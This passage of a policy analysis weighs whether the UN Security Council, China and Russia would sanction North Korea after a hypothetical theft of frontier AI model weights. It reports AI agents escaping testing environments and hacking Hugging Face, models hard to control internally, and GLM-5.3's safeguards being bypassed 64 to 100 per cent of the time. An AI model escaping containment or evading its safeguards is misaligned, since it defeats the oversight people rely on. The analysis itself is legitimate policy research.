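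Such a duty has precedents. From 2009, states had to refuse fuel to North Korean ships suspected of carrying banned goods, and resolution 2397 forbids insurance for ships that a state has "reasonable grounds to believe" broke the sanctions. The "reasonable grounds" test would also suit hosting firms, which can rarely be certain who a customer is. It would catch careless firms without punishing every firm that a hacker deceives.

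Such a duty could limit how widely North Korea used the model, but probably couldn't prevent all use. A small team might need only a few well-equipped servers, which North Korea could smuggle in or might already own. Running thousands of copies at once, or training the model further, would take far more chips and be harder to hide. Hackers can also break into other people's cloud accounts and use computing that, like the weights, no one willingly supplied.

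The Council has harsher powers against North Korea itself. Article 41 mentions cutting off communications, so the Council could order states to sever the country's internet links. Article 42 would let it authorise an attack on a data centre. Neither measure would help much if the hackers kept copies of the weights in several countries.

The broadest measure would be a general resolution on AI modelled on resolution 1540. It could require every state to make developers secure the weights of the most capable models, to punish theft and trafficking, and to control exports. It would bind the United States and China as well as North Korea, and could fill the gap left by the lack of a treaty. To cover a North Korean theft, it would have to drop resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, because the ban would otherwise exempt hackers working for a government, such as the Lazarus Group.

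The drafters would also have to say which models the rules cover. Resolution 1540 could refer to existing treaties and control lists, but there is no treaty to cite for AI. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easy to write, but it might soon cover too many models or too few.

The history of resolution 1540 suggests that drafting would be slow and the result narrower than its sponsors wanted. Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005) describes how a proposal mainly for countering proliferation became a more focused code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recalls that the resolution "was not easily adopted" and that over a third of the UN's members took part in an open debate six days before the vote. Even a good text would do little about weights North Korea already had.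 It would mostly protect the next model, which may matter more if AI improves so quickly that the stolen one soon falls behind.

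## Would China and Russia have reasons to act together against such a theft?

China has an interest in keeping a frontier AI model out of North Korean hands, and Russia probably has a weaker one. Neither interest looks strong enough to make them vote together as they did in 2017 if hackers stole a model that anyone can already pay to use. They would be more likely to act together if the stolen model were far ahead of the models anyone can download, and more likely still if North Korea then used it against China. Even then, Russia could veto a resolution alone, as it did in 2024 when it ended the Panel of Experts.

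### Why they might act together

The great powers have long kept nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, even while they were rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think these powers could do the same with AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect the United States and China to compete hard, but argue that nations share an interest in keeping AI chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and "small pariah states". They also want states to protect the weights of the most advanced models.

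China and Russia would have reason to act together mainly because the theft would make their own power grids less safe. Attackers often have the advantage, since software in power and water systems can go unpatched for years and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. A capable model could let a weak state do damage that used to take a strong one.

North Korean hackers have attacked neighbouring countries, and the Lazarus Group's reported victims include Russian defence and energy companies. A stolen AI model might also attack targets that nobody in Pyongyang had chosen. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of its testing environments in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If OpenAI could lose control of agents it had built, hackers running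 a copied model could lose control of it too.

The model's developer could do little to help. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains the problem for open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and most of its explanation also applies to stolen models. A developer can monitor users, ban them or withdraw a model only while it controls access. Anyone who has the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

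Chinese officials have said they worry about dangerous technology. In the Council's first debate on AI, in 2023, China warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse" (Zhang Weilan, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, 2026). China also published a third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026. At a Council briefing in March 2026 on the committee that oversees resolution 1540, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that "non-proliferation is a global challenge" (Xinhua, *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation*, 2026). But he also asked members to recognise every nation's legitimate concerns, which is close to how China defends North Korea.

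The Chinese company Moonshot AI measured the ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to write working exploits (code that breaks into a system through a flaw) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the model's weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). So at least one leading Chinese laboratory thinks spreading this ability is dangerous, though the Chinese government may or may not agree.

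Russia has said less about misuse, but in 2017 its officials privately feared that North Korea might sell weapons technology. That fear applies even more to a file of weights, which would be much easier to sell than a missile part because the seller keeps the original.

China and Russia could also support a resolution without giving up much. Naming some hackers, or forbidding hosting firms to rent them servers, would cost Chinese companies far less than the 2017 trade bans did, and wouldn't raise the humanitarian objections of 2022.

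The Council can still agree on something about technology. In September 2026 it was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after talks that Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) called tense, over the wording on new technology and which groups to name. But unlike terrorists, North Korea has two friends on the Council, China and Russia.

### Why they might not

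Hendrycks and his co-authors' argument is strongest when applied to terrorists and weaker when applied to pariah states. Russia sees North Korea as a supplier of ammunition and soldiers rather than a pariah, and China has just received Kim on a state visit. Neither government has much reason to think it would be North Korea's main target.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also contains a good argument against joint action. It describes states guarding their relative power and watching each other's AI projects, and it recommends espionage and sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly on advanced AI. A government that thinks this way would want to keep the option of hacking American laboratories, so it wouldn't want the Council to call such hacking a threat to peace unless the text concerned only North Korea.

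The victim would also be an American company. If China and Russia see the United States as their main rival, its loss of a secret is not obviously bad for them, and they might even hope for a copy of the stolen model. Russia would gain more from a copy than China, because no Russian model is close to the frontier. China has strong models of its own, though it would still learn something from the weights of a better one. Russia already trades with North Korea in ways that the sanctions forbid, and a stolen model could become part of that trade. There is no evidence that anyone has offered such a deal, but the possibility gives Russia a reason not to act that it did not have over missiles in 2017.

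Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's relations with Washington have been worse than they were in 2017. China's have been mixed. Trump escalated the trade war in 2025, and China answered with export controls on rare earths, the metals that electronics makers need. In September 2026 Trump received Xi in Washington and was "remarkably warm" to him, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, an Associated Press report (Wu, 2026). The two leaders extended their trade truce, but only by two months.

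That summit also produced the most useful new arrangement for handling an AI theft. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official versions, which match closely, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Before the summit, economic officials had discussed giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two countries had nothing like this for AI in 2017. But the arrangement doesn't include Russia, and the official wording doesn't define an incident, so it may cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face but not thefts.

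### Would they believe the accusation?

North Korea's neighbours track its missile launches, and Pyongyang usually announces them. In 2017 and 2022, nobody on the Council disputed that the tests had taken place. But North Korea denies its hacking, as it did after the Binance theft.

The theft of weights would be harder to prove than the theft of cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency transfers are recorded on a public ledger, so private analysts can trace them and check part of what the FBI says. Copying a file leaves traces mainly in the victim's logs. The United States would have to show that someone took the whole file, that the thieves worked for North Korea and that the copy was usable. Much of the proof might come from intercepted messages or spying on North Korean networks, and publishing it would show North Korea how the United States had found out.

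American agencies could share the evidence privately with Beijing, perhaps through the new channel. But China chose not to engage with the accusation over Binance, and without the Panel of Experts no UN body could independently assess the evidence.

Uncertainty about who was responsible might also push China to cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that difficulty in tracing AI-assisted attacks raises the risk of escalation between great powers. If North Koreans used servers or front companies in China, Washington might suspect Beijing of helping them. China would then have a good reason to investigate and share its findings, which it could do without voting for any Council measure.

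### How much would North Korea gain?

A theft adds danger only to the extent that the stolen model is better than the models North Korea can get for free. By that measure, stealing a publicly available model would matter for months rather than years.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models' general scores on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level that the best closed model had passed 93 days earlier. The gap is wider for hacking. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the best closed models of six to seven months before. AISI found a gap of four to seven months in July, and reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap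 had broadly held.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap to the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI, 8 December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The last figure is counted from June, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, to November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. AISI found that the two models performed about equally on three simulated networks. Moonshot had reduced Kimi's ability to write exploits, so the result suggests either that the reduction had limited effect on longer attacks or that Kimi would otherwise have done even better.

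These gaps look short compared with the time the Council takes to act. It took 82 days to respond to North Korea's nuclear test of September 2016. If North Korean hackers stole the best public model and free models stayed 93 days behind, North Korea would have only 11 days of its general lead left by day 82. If the gap in hacking ability is six to seven months, roughly two-fifths of it would have passed. New sanctions on that particular model would arrive late.

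North Korea can also do a lot with AI models that are already free. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the model's developer, so it has some interest in that finding. But Epoch AI also found the model dangerous. Its *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each, which the people who robbed Binance could easily afford.

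China could conclude from this that the theft of a slightly better model changes little and does not need a resolution. Or it could worry that the danger is already growing and that a better model would add to it. The first position is easier for China, because the second would invite other members to ask why Chinese companies publish such models.

Stealing a model that a laboratory has not released could give a thief a longer lead. Raschka notes that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores he compares at an earlier date. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to control in internal tests. If a company kept a model private for four months and free models matched it three months after its release, someone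 who stole it on the day it was finished would be seven months ahead of everyone who relies on free models, and defenders would have had no chance to practise against it.

Hardware limits would reduce the benefit of any theft. AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) reports that Kimsuky has set up tools for running models, including Ollama and GPT4All. People mostly use these two to run small models on ordinary computers. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a single AI chip. A stolen model of that size would need several linked chips to run one copy at a useful speed.

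### The quarrel over copying

The United States has accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by distillation (training on a model's answers, without its weights). The FBI helped issue the warning about those firms and has also been blaming North Korea for hacking, so Chinese officials would be judging an accusation of theft from people who also accuse Chinese companies.

The dispute would affect the wording of a resolution. If a draft condemned "copying" advanced models, Washington could later cite it against Chinese laboratories, so Chinese diplomats would probably insist on language limited to North Koreans who break into computers and steal model weights. That change seems achievable, because the Americans made larger changes in September 2017 and a narrow text would still serve their purpose against North Korea.

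Agreeing to deny North Korea computing power would be harder. In the Council's July 2023 debate, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing other countries' technology to keep its own dominance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China hits out at 'a certain country'*. In December 2024 his successor, Fu Cong, opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", according to Minlu Zhang's *China's envoy* (2024). Both complaints fit the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Beijing might see a UN duty to check who rents AI chips as the same policy under UN authority, even if it applied only to North Korea.

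Analysts also disagree about how much Chinese companies depend on distillation, a question that Epoch AI took up in April 2026. Beijing has more to fear from any rule on copying if they depend on it heavily. If they don't, it can more easily support such a rule and has less use for a stolen American model.

### What Washington could do alone

China voted for sanctions in 2017 in large part because of what the United States might have done if the Council had not acted. After an AI theft, the United States could penalize Chinese banks and hosting firms, launch cyberattacks on the servers holding copies of the stolen AI or, at the extreme, use military force.

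Washington could still cut a Chinese bank off from dollars, but the threat is probably weaker than it was. China has since shown that it can retaliate, and in September 2026 the White House was still trying to get rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to Wu. Trump would risk a trade truce and, if he still hoped to meet Kim, a summit. Washington did not impose such penalties even after the Binance theft.

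Sabotage may now be the more believable threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes options ranging from secret operations against AI training to physical attacks on data centres. These are meant for use between rival superpowers, but a government could use the same methods on a data centre in North Korea. If the copies were on rented servers in China, the United States would have to break into Chinese computers to reach them, which Beijing would very much like to avoid.

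China could most easily avoid American pressure by shutting down the servers itself, using the existing asset freeze and saying nothing in public. Washington would get most of what it wanted, and Beijing would not have to side with it against Kim. American pressure led to a yes vote in 2017, but this time it might lead to a quiet police operation. The United States and China would still be acting together, but outside the Council.

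Pressure on Russia would have less effect. The United States already sanctions it heavily, and Russia has found other ways to trade.

### What the permanent members have said about AI

The permanent members are also divided over whether the UN should regulate AI, but not along the same lines as over North Korea.

Britain convened the Council's first debate on AI in July 2023. At the time, Russia doubted that enough was known about AI to treat it as a threat to international stability. In December 2024, with Antony Blinken chairing the Council for the United States, the British diplomat James Kariuki praised Washington's leadership on AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on the subject (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

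American policy then changed under President Trump. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. At the same meeting, Chinese Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for a consensus on global governance, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

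All five spoke again on 23 September 2026, at the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of the most capable models. Xinhua's Chinese-language report summarises their positions:

- France, which called the meeting, wanted states to write common rules within the UN and build a global system of AI governance.
- China asked for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security.
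- Britain said governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are open about what they do.
- The United States said that rapid progress was no reason to pause.
- Russia said that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on the controls itself.

France also argued that the Council should deal with AI because AI makes dangerous knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get, the Center on International Cooperation reports. That argument would apply directly to stolen weights. Kratsios replied that international discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

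The United States and Russia both resist international control of AI, while China, France and Britain want more common rules. This split makes it harder to pass a general resolution on securing AI models, similar to resolution 1540. The United States, the most likely victim of a theft, might block it. China might ask for a larger UN role in AI in exchange for its vote, which the Trump administration would probably refuse.

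A resolution about North Korean hackers that barely mentioned AI would avoid most of this. At the September meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended narrow agreements that every country can support, and such a resolution would fit that advice. His example was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Every permanent member has already accepted a ban on biological weapons, but none has accepted one on stealing secrets.

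UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council on 24 November that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and on ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Six days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed working through the G20 instead. The UK Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes all five permanent members of the Council but not North Korea. The compact would not be binding in the way a Council resolution is, and as announced it does not cover theft. But a duty to disclose incidents could make it harder for a company to hide one.

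### Three possible thefts

In 2017 North Korea's act was undeniable, it hurt China's interests, Beijing saw risks in refusing to vote for sanctions, and Russia was willing to go along with them. The table gives a judgement of how far these four conditions would hold in three cases. The percentages are also judgements, not the output of a model. They apply only if the United States puts a draft with binding measures against North Korea to a vote within six months of announcing the theft.

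| | Publicly offered model | Unreleased model with severe hacking ability | Theft followed by attacks on China or Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the act undeniable? | No | No | The damage is, the culprit may not be |
| Does it hurt China's interests? | Slightly | Yes, but China may want a copy | Yes, if China is hit |
| Would refusing look costly to China? | Hardly | Somewhat, because of possible sabotage | Somewhat |
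| Would Russia go along? | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps |
| China and Russia both vote yes | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| Neither vetoes | 4% | 13% | 30% |

If hackers stole a model that companies already offer to the public, the case would have almost nothing in common with 2017. Free models would probably match the stolen one within months, and China could reasonably say so. Washington would probably not risk the trade truce over it. China and Russia have refused even to criticise missile tests since 2021, so they would have little reason to condemn a theft that is less visible and, to them, less serious. A draft that only named a few hackers might do slightly better, but neither government would gain anything by letting it through.

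An unreleased model that could break into well-defended networks would worry Beijing much more. But the United States would struggle to use that worry. To convince China, American officials would have to explain what the model could do, which would reveal how far ahead an American laboratory was. China might then be more interested in stealing the model itself than in punishing North Korea for the theft. Washington might well decide to keep the theft secret while it tried to destroy the copies, in which case the Council would never vote.

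If a vote took place, China would be more likely to abstain than to vote yes. By abstaining, it could let the measures pass and still tell Kim that it had not supported them. By voting yes, China would publicly oppose Kim, and it would probably want something from Washington in return, as it did in 2017. Russia is the larger obstacle because it would have little reason to hold back a veto if it hoped for a copy of the model.

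Attacks on China would come closest to recreating the conditions of 2017, when Kim's tests embarrassed and endangered China, his main protector. Chinese officials could see for themselves that hospitals or banks had stopped working, and could investigate the attack without relying on American intelligence. They have also punished North Korea before when it suited them. But China accounts for nearly all of North Korea's trade, so it doesn't need the Council to punish Kim. It could slow fuel deliveries without explaining why. A Council vote would appeal to China mainly if it wanted other countries to close servers and front companies that it could not reach.

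Attacks on Russia would probably achieve less. The Lazarus Group's attacks on Russian companies did not stop Russia's veto in 2022, and since then Russia has come to rely on North Korean shells and soldiers. An attack that blacked out a Russian city might change Russia's position, but Moscow could also blame Ukraine or the United States, especially if the stolen model was American. If China had been hit as well and wanted a resolution, Russia might abstain to avoid opposing Beijing on a matter of Chinese security. This is the most likely way for sanctions over an AI theft to pass, though without the unanimity of 2017.
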